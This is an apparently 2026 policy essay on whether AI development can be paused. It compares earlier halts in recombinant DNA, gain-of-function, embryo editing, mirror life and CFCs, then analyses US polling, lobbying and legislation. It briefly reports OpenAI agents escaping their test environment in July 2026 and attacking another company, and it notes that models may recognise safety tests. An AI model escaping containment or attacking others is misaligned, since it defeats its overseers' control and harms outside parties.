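Biologists have stopped work they valued before it hurt anyone, and governments have limited a profitable group of chemicals while scientists still disagreed about some of the damage. To support a pause in AI, the signatories of the 2023 open letter wrote that society had paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, and gave human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, gave a longer list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) in response to people who assumed that nobody ever turns down a useful technology.

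Such cases can also test whether a halt depends on a reason that others can understand and check. If such a reason is necessary, nobody should have stopped without one, and if it is sufficient, everyone who had one should have stopped. Six cases are too few to settle this, especially since most of them are well known because people did stop, but they rule out some simple answers.

### Recombinant DNA

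In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He then meant to put the result into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object that *E. coli* was "a bug that grows in your gut", according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment.

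By 1973 researchers could join DNA from almost any two organisms, and more of them were worried. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would hold back some worthwhile experiments.

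This letter answered the four questions better than the 2023 letter did. It warned that altered gut bacteria might spread among people, and it called for an immediate halt because several groups were already planning such experiments. The halt would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or could prevent the altered DNA from spreading. Meanwhile, they would study the hazards, draft guidelines and hold an international meeting early the next year. The signatories had almost no data, but any molecular biologist could follow the argument and judge whether it was plausible.

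Berg (2004) recalled in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that many scientists protested, but everyone complied. About seven months later, in February 1975, some 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to continue the moratorium. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end it without the strict rules that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

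The scientists had learned little about the danger, and the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* gives "this ignorance" as the reason for continued caution. But they had found a way to continue by breeding bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and one group designed a safer virus at the conference. On the last morning, the biologist Sydney Brenner asked for a vote on the words "the pause is over", and an overwhelming majority agreed. Only four or five people opposed the full statement, which still put off some experiments, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

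The scientists also had a selfish reason to agree. The evening before, a panel of lawyers had told them about lawsuits and government inspectors. Fredrickson thought this made them more determined to write the rules themselves.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in July 1976. These matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. For one level, researchers had to use bacteria with only about a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the lab. The NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for the vast majority of the work, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains. Legislators proposed laws, but none passed. The NIH did not relax the rules substantially until the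 end of 1978.

The feared epidemics did not happen. Berg reported that hundreds of millions of experiments over 30 years had produced no documented hazard to public health. A reason can therefore be good enough to stop a whole field and still turn out to be wrong.

Money had little influence at Asilomar. Fredrickson's list of participants includes only about five people from companies. But Stanford had filed a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the biochemist Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes the growing tension between safety and business in those years. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) found that local regulation around Boston helped the biotechnology industry to operate there. But an industry that benefits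 from clear rules may still refuse to stop work until the rules are ready.

Berg doubted that his method would work again. In 1974 the public learned of the danger suddenly, from the scientists who had the most to lose, and those scientists settled the matter before a lasting opposition could form. He thought a similar conference on a question full of economic self-interest or religious conflict would end in acrimony. Frontier AI is full of economic self-interest. Its researchers raised the alarm themselves, as the biologists had, but an AI company that waits risks losing its customers and investors, whereas a biologist who waited seven months risked losing credit for a discovery.

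The computer scientist Andrew Ng disputed the comparison on different grounds in April 2023, when he argued against the open letter. He saw no realistic risk that an AI would escape as an infectious disease might. His distinction is weaker since OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026, but it still partly holds, because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and the company could turn them off, which isn't possible with an epidemic.

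### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other agent to give it new properties. In the disputed experiments, scientists make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease to learn how a pandemic might start. After two teams made a strain of bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012. The pause ended up lasting a year.

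The White House imposed a longer pause in October 2014, when it stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. That summer, staff at federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The pause covered 21 projects, though the NIH later let 10 of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals for such experiments.

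Although none of the accidents had involved the kind of experiment that the government stopped, they showed that good laboratories make mistakes. This was one step in the argument against making a pandemic virus. Virologists could judge the rest of the argument, but they disagreed about whether the knowledge was worth the risk. The government could stop the research without settling their disagreement because it was funding the work.

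In 2025 the government used this power again, more widely, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The agencies suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) then banned federal money for seven kinds of experiment. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The suspensions continue until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up a new review system.

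The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had long argued for tighter control of this research, but he thought the new policy might be both too lax and too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said its purpose was to chill all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported. When a government can stop work without persuading anyone, it has less need to say exactly what is dangerous. It may then stop harmless projects and lose the support of people who agree with its aim.

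The policy does not yet stop privately funded research, for which the government says it needs further legislation. This gap matters little because most of the field's funding is public, but AI companies pay for frontier training themselves. The US government has no grant to withdraw from them, so it would need a law, or a power such as the export controls it used against Fable 5, to stop them.

### Gene editing before and after He Jiankui

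CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it practical to edit human embryos. If doctors start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, the child can pass the changes on to later generations. In 2015 a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, publicly discouraged any attempt to do this. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 article, points out that these events followed the pattern of the 1970s, when scientists talked informally, published a call to stop and then held a conference.

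As with the 2023 letter on AI, nobody had the job of deciding when the conditions were met. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos in which he had altered the CCR5 gene, hoping to protect them from HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but had not warned about them publicly. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

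The breach strengthened the halt. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, again including Berg, called for a global moratorium of fixed length. Governments never agreed on one, but many already had their own laws against starting pregnancies with edited embryos. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries whose policies they examined prohibited the practice, five with exceptions. China made it a crime in 2021. By 2025, no other scientist had announced a birth like those in He's experiment.

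Supporters of this halt had different reasons. Geneticists could check that the tool sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place, or changes only some of an embryo's cells. Other people objected to designing children at all, whatever experiments showed. Soares criticised the July 2026 letter on AI for hiding such differences. In gene editing they did little harm, because hardly anyone lost much by stopping. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one.

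Grace finds this case notable because genetic changes could make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue them, even without a formal agreement. But a country would wait decades for edited children to grow up, whereas an AI company can sell a better model within weeks of finishing it. Commercial interest in embryo editing is also growing, which may soon make this halt harder to maintain. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study such editing.

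A halt in AI also might not survive a breach as this moratorium did. He Jiankui's experiment endangered a few children, but a single uncontrolled AI might be enough to ruin everybody, in which case punishing the first offender would come too late.

### A warning about an organism nobody can build

Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists yet, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

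In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and they might fail to recognise mirror ones. The bacteria could then grow in people, animals and plants, which would provide mild conditions and plenty of nutrients. *Microbial Primer* explains that even mirror bacteria that made no toxins would be extremely dangerous. No laboratory can guarantee that they would never escape.

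Some of the people who gave the warning had wanted to build mirror life. The geneticist George Church was one of the 38, and *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the enthusiasm for the idea in *Regenesis*, his book with Ed Regis. Church and Regis had proposed that mirror organisms would be safe because they would not interact with other life. The later warning relied on much the same property, since an organism that other life cannot infect or digest has few natural enemies.

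*Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that the scientists reversed the burden of proof, holding that nobody should create mirror life unless data dispel the concern. Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. The US policy of July 2026 bars federal money for making mirror organisms, but by that summer no government had passed a law against making them, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban the research. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that pretty much everyone agreed on the danger.

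This is good evidence that an argument can persuade people without an accident or a demonstration. Specialists in immunology, ecology and chemistry could each check the part they knew, and most of the argument's steps rest on well-tested biology. The last steps of the argument that AI could take over don't rest on equally settled science.

Scientists also gave up very little by stopping. Chemists can still make individual mirror molecules, which may become useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. They disagree about how close to a living cell their work may come, but nobody has to give up a product. In AI, the valuable part and the dangerous part are harder to separate. A model that can run a long research project for a customer can also run one to improve itself. The proposal to ban only superintelligence depends on developers being able to separate the two, as its supporters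 believe they can.

The condition for ending the halt on creating mirror life may be impossible to meet. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* quotes experts at a UK government meeting in January 2025: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". The experiments forbidden at Asilomar were also the ones that would have shown whether they were dangerous. Amodei similarly objected that the AI models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from. Biologists can accept an indefinite halt because they lose very little by it, but AI companies would lose a great deal.

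### Ozone: a treaty before the cause was settled

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

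Governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer in March 1985 without agreeing to any cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each spring. No one had predicted this "hole", and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine, air movements or solar activity was causing it.

Negotiations on cuts began in December 1986, while this argument continued. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. That day, a NASA aircraft flying through the hole measured high levels of a chlorine compound exactly where the ozone was low. The researchers announced their first findings two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later stressed that the parties had accepted real costs because of a theory about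 future harm, without firm data.

The negotiators had a reason that others could understand and check, even though the treaty can seem to show that none was needed. Scientists had been testing the 1974 theory for 13 years, and a large international assessment had supported it in 1986. The unsettled question was why one region was losing ozone so much faster than the theory predicted. People could see pictures of the hole and understand the risk of skin cancer, and they did not need to know which explanation was correct to think that more chlorine was a bad idea.

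Better evidence led to stricter limits on CFCs. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them. In 1990 governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and later brought the date forward. The first agreement was weak, but it was useful because governments could tighten it without starting again.

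In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributed much of the treaty's success to the balance of costs and benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits at more than $1 trillion even if no other country joined, mostly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. In the two-company model, this corresponds to the case where the danger is so high that a company does best to stop whatever its rival does.

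The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 they helped poorer countries pay for the change. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could expect to sell the substitutes, so DuPont, for example, could give up CFCs and stay in the refrigerant business.

Like CFCs, AI has few producers, but an AI company has no harmless substitute that does everything its best model does. AI researchers also can't measure the danger as directly as scientists measured chlorine from aircraft. The closest equivalent would be a test for bad aims that every country trusted and that a model could not recognise as a test.

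### Climate change: a good reason and no halt

Scientists have known since the 19th century that carbon dioxide traps heat. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and nearly every government has since signed agreements that accept that global warming is dangerous. Independent groups in many countries measure the warming. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024.

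The thesis explains part of the delay, especially in the United States. The reason was hard to understand and check because the harm is slow and statistical, and some oil companies paid for campaigns that spread doubt. But the thesis doesn't explain why governments that publicly accept the science continue to approve oil fields. Their ministers can state the danger, the remedy and a target date, but they are unwilling to make voters pay for much of the remedy when most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

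Sunstein cited an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first treaty with binding cuts for rich countries, would have cost the United States about $325 billion and brought it only $12 billion in benefits. The benefit figure is disputable, since other economists put the damage from warming far higher. But even if the benefits were estimated generously, a country would be strongly tempted to let others make the cuts, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

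Countries have made the most progress where they found a substitute. Coal supplied about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the country's last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024. Gas and wind became good alternatives and a tax made coal more expensive, though British voters learned nothing decisive about carbon dioxide in those 12 years.

AI is like fossil fuel in its commercial value and number of users, but far fewer people would have to stop. Billions of people burn fuel, while only a few companies can train a frontier model. The expected harm also differs, because an AI catastrophe could come within years and would not spare the company or country that caused it. A director who believed this would have a stronger personal reason to stop than the head of an oil company has, but a director who didn't would consider only the lost sales.

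### What mattered besides the reason

| Case | Who had to stop | What it cost them | Reason shown | Who could check it | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Molecular biologists | Delayed experiments | Altered gut bacteria might spread | Specialists, with few data | 7 months | Safer bacteria and agreed rules |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | 21 federally funded projects | Grants and research time | A pandemic virus might escape | Specialists, who disagreed | 3 years 2 months | A review procedure |
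| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Embryo researchers and clinics | Little, since embryo testing exists | Harm to children; moral objections | Geneticists, on safety | Continuing, with one known breach | Nothing yet |
| Mirror life, 2024 | A few laboratories | A distant research goal | Immune systems might not respond | Specialists in several fields | Continuing | Nothing yet |
| CFCs, 1987 | Chemical companies and their customers | About $21 billion in the US, by one estimate | Chlorine destroys ozone | Atmospheric scientists, by measurement | Permanent | No end planned |
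| Fossil fuels | Almost everyone | Very large | Carbon dioxide warms the planet | Scientists in every country | No halt | Does not apply |

In each of the five halts, someone could explain in a sentence or two how the harm would happen, but nobody had proof that it would. People therefore seem to need a stated mechanism, but not proof, before they agree to stop. A party that controls the money can halt work with less justification, as the suspended tuberculosis projects show. Climate change shows that even an excellent reason does not guarantee a halt.

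The other features tend to occur together, so it is harder to say which matters most. The biologists were few, depended on public funds and had little to sell. The best comparison is between ozone and climate, because many of the same governments considered similar kinds of evidence on both within a few years. CFCs had fewer producers and cheaper substitutes than fossil fuels, and a country that acted alone gained more. Britain's move away from coal suggests that substitutes are especially important, since the other differences between CFCs and fossil fuels remained.

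Frontier AI clearly has only one of these features, the small number of producers. No public funder controls it, its commercial value is enormous, and weaker or specialised models can do only part of what the best ones do. A pause would therefore need a stronger reason than the biologists had, or a way to reduce the companies' losses.

Timing makes a pause in AI harder to agree on. The biologists stopped two years before Genentech existed, and scientists warned of mirror life decades before anyone could sell it. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, too many people depend on the technology to change it easily. When the open letter appeared in 2023, millions of people were already using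 ChatGPT, and the signatories had little evidence about stronger models. By 2026 the evidence was much better, but the AI business had also grown much larger.

Cheating was also easier for the biologists to detect. Fredrickson observed that scientists who make a discovery will usually make it known, because the reward is credit for being first. Someone who broke the 1974 moratorium would have gained little without publishing the result, and He Jiankui announced his own breach. A company that trains a better AI model, however, can profit by using it for its own research without telling anyone.

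States that want weapons have the same motive for secrecy. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the Asilomar meeting, which individual scientists organised, with the convention, which was a treaty between states. The Soviet Union, whose scientists had attended Asilomar, joined the treaty but secretly went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no system of inspection, unlike the later nuclear agreements that people often propose as a model for AI.

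## How public worry becomes law, or does not

Biologists could halt their experiments by writing to one another, partly because few of them had anything to sell. A lasting pause among American AI companies would probably need an act of Congress. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, yet Congress had passed no law to slow it by the midterm elections of November 2026. John Kingdon, the political scientist whose work Birkland built on, suggests where to look for the reason.

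Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. A condition people have put up with becomes a problem when they decide somebody should do something about it. Proposals come from specialists, who may work on one for years before anybody wants it. The proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would vote on them. Politics covers the public mood, pressure from organised interests, and who holds office. When all three come together, a "policy window" opens, but it can close within weeks.

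This account is easy to abuse, since after any failure someone can say the moment wasn't right. It is more useful to look at each condition separately, using evidence other than the failure itself.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The AP-NORC Center, which polls for the Associated Press, asked 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 about the speed of AI development in the United States. Sixty-four percent thought it was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

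The summer's accidents do not seem to have created this worry. In February, before any of them, 63% of adults already thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two polls are not strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the September poll picked a speed. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly". Neither figure suggests that the attack on Hugging Face led many more people to support a slowdown.

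In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, which together make the 73% reported in headlines. A person who puts the danger at 1% could honestly answer "somewhat concerned". When the pollsters asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many of the 52% might be content with a law against misuse.

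In the same survey, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, and 81% put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026).

Support for a pause depends heavily on which other options a poll offers. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least about a third must have supported both, although the two policies are incompatible. When Quinnipiac made people choose one of four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS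 News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not to stop it. A senator who reads these polls will find more support for slowing AI development than for pausing it.

Small changes in wording matter too. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules, asked 1,007 likely voters to agree or disagree with several statements. According to the institute's page *The AI Safety Majority*, 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI more intelligent than people until they can demonstrate control over it. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, and the word "until" allowed those who want the technology eventually to agree as well. In late September the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter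 than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% were opposed.

Voters in the two parties still mostly agree on what they want, but they have started to differ in how afraid they are. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If this continues, a Republican legislator will have less reason to support a slowdown, even if the case for one is clear.

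### How much voters care

Voters' agreement on an issue does not reliably show its salience, or how much they care about it compared with other issues. In a September 2026 poll, 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues, as Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development*. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wants stricter AI laws. He had reason to hope for a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable.

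Other polls found similar priorities. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, a Gallup report (Saad, 2026), lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' top concerns. Inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years, and the share naming it reached a new high in October, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026). In a spring poll summarized by Tradebytes (2026), 2% named AI as their most important issue.

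Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers to pick the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Of these staffers, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI or data centres.

If AI is the top issue for 2% of voters, a legislator who ignores it offends only that 2% on their top issue, and some of them may want faster AI development. A company whose product the law would restrict pays far more attention to it than most voters do. Congress often passes laws on subjects that most voters never consider, but organised groups influence those laws more than opinion polls do.

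The public is also worried about several different problems. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and her colleague that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. About eight in ten adults in that poll wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. A politician can respond to Theusch with a jobs bill that doesn't mention training runs. In Kingdon's terms, Americans recognise AI as a problem, but many of them have in mind a different problem from the one a pause would solve.

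### Washington's answer to the September calls

If a slowdown was possible at any time in 2026, it was in mid-September. Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for one, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company two months earlier, and an election was seven weeks away.

President Trump began to reduce the chance of a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. In Ireland on 13 September, he told reporters that the United States led China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said "we can put guardrails", but complained of "negative forces" "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he phoned in to a conference where Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was speaking, and called the concern "a hoax". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also quotes him as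 saying that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

Trump thus denied the danger and also feared losing the lead over China. Better evidence might change his mind about the danger. It would do less to ease his fear about China, because a president who fully believed Amodei's essay might still expect the Chinese to keep developing AI.

He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Trump concluded that the request was a trick, although economists usually treat a request against one's own interest as a sign of sincerity. David Sacks, who had earlier alleged regulatory capture, offered another motive when he told the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

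Garekar found that congressional leaders thought something should be done but had neither firm plans nor the will to regulate. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had argued in 2025 that letting 50 states regulate AI separately had implications for national security. That argument supports a single set of national rules, but Mousicos noted that no federal AI law had followed by 30 October, a month after Trump's summit with the AI companies.

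The most prominent call for a halt in Congress came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who in December 2025 proposed a national moratorium on building new data centres for AI. He wanted to give democracy time to catch up and to ensure that the benefits did not go only to the very rich. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would stop construction until Congress had passed safeguards. Voters can understand a ban on construction more easily than a limit on training, and inspectors can check it from outside the site. But companies could go on training stronger models in the data centres they already had, and better methods would let them do more with the same chips.

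A year earlier, in September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a narrower proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme before deploying them, and fine those who refused at least $1 million a day. It might eventually allow the government to keep a dangerous model off the market, but it was not written to slow frontier AI development as a whole.

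Kingdon advises anyone who wants a law to have the proposal ready before the policy window opens. The industry's own proposals were vaguer in September than they became later. Amodei did not describe a law under which a qualified agency could block a training run if a model's capabilities had outgrown its safeguards until 30 November, 11 weeks after his first essay and almost four weeks after the election. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, called this close to a licence to train and noted that OpenAI's essay of the same day included no government role or means of enforcement.

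### The case for not slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown also argue that it would lead to avoidable deaths. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths are "a form of murder" if an AI could have prevented them but was stopped from existing. If AI will soon help cure cancer, a year's delay means a year of deaths that doctors could have prevented.

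The harm from delay is real, and we can estimate how much it should count. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a one-year pause delayed advances that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, which is a generous assumption for a single year. The pause would then lead to about six million deaths. A disaster that killed everyone would kill more than eight billion people, so the pause would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by about 0.075 percentage points or more.

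Andreessen would not accept the comparison, because he thinks the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a "category error". Huang also dismisses the risks as overblown. They disagree with Christiano mostly about the probability of disaster, since almost everyone who fears AI agrees that it could do a great deal for medicine. The calculation also assumes that a pause would reduce the danger. If a pause only let a less careful developer take the lead, it could lead to six million deaths and make disaster more likely.

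Trump's argument about China depends on that possibility. Whoever leads in AI may gain lasting military and economic power, and a pause that bound only American companies would let Chinese ones catch up. Voters find this less persuasive than he does. In December 2025, eight in ten favoured a careful approach to AI, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). Slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC survey gave high priority to competing with China. Voters could still be wrong. Whether the lead is worth the risk depends on how long it is and whether China would stop too.

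### Who would lose money

Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion, much of it on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The country as a whole has gained much less so far. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or a little under $100 billion a year, because most of the money goes on imports. He put the gain at about 0.6% with the stock market boom included, and called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

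Shareholders have far more at stake. In autumn 2025 JPMorgan counted 30 AI-linked companies that made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies. Those 30 companies were worth roughly $25 trillion. If news of a pause reduced their share prices by a fifth, shareholders would lose about $5 trillion, some 50 times the yearly gain in Furman's first estimate. Many of these shareholders are saving for retirement. A president who watches the stock market has a strong reason to avoid a pause, even though ending the construction boom would do only modest damage to the economy at first.

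The industry also spends on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by Andreessen's firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Meta set aside about $65 million for state races. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. In these figures, opponents of strict rules have more than nine times as much money as supporters of safeguards.

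Such money might affect even legislators who never receive any. Bores sponsored New York's AI safety law, became a top target of the industry, and lost his race for Congress. Candidates lose for many reasons, and nobody can say that the advertising decided this race. Other legislators may still conclude that a safety bill will bring them well-funded opponents and little support from voters, who rank AI low among their concerns.

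### What the midterms change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, Parekh reported, and some senators want a special committee on AI. The new majority will choose which bills get hearings and can summon company executives to testify, so it can keep attention on the problem and prepare a proposal.

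Public worry can't make law by itself. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Unless Trump changes his mind, a law to slow AI would need many Republican votes before his term ends in January 2029. There is some hope of getting them, since 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, but those Republicans would have to care enough to oppose their own president.

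The election may have had more effect outside Washington. Candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Unlike superintelligence, a data centre affects voters' electricity bills and water, which ties it to the cost of living, the issue they care about most. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

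### What legislators did pass

The European Union tightened some of its AI rules and loosened others in a single law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force in July 2026. The law bans "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nude images, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The law also postponed the duties for high-risk AI, such as programs that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. It delayed them by 16 months for some systems, to December 2027, and by 12 months for others, to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

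The ban was not in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025, which aimed to make the rules simpler and cheaper to follow. Around the new year, users of Musk's chatbot Grok began making sexualised images of women and children from ordinary photographs, and European legislators added the ban to the bill they were already discussing. This closely fits Kingdon's account, because a shocking problem appeared, the remedy could be written in a sentence or two, and a bill was already going through Parliament for other reasons.

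The US Congress acted on the same harm with the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nudes of her, campaigned for the law. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

States have passed the main American laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. These developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, became law that December and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.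 The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had that ban removed.

These laws let outsiders learn more about a danger, but they do not let either state stop a training run. They are still useful to anyone who wants a pause, because they help turn a company's private knowledge into a reason others can check.

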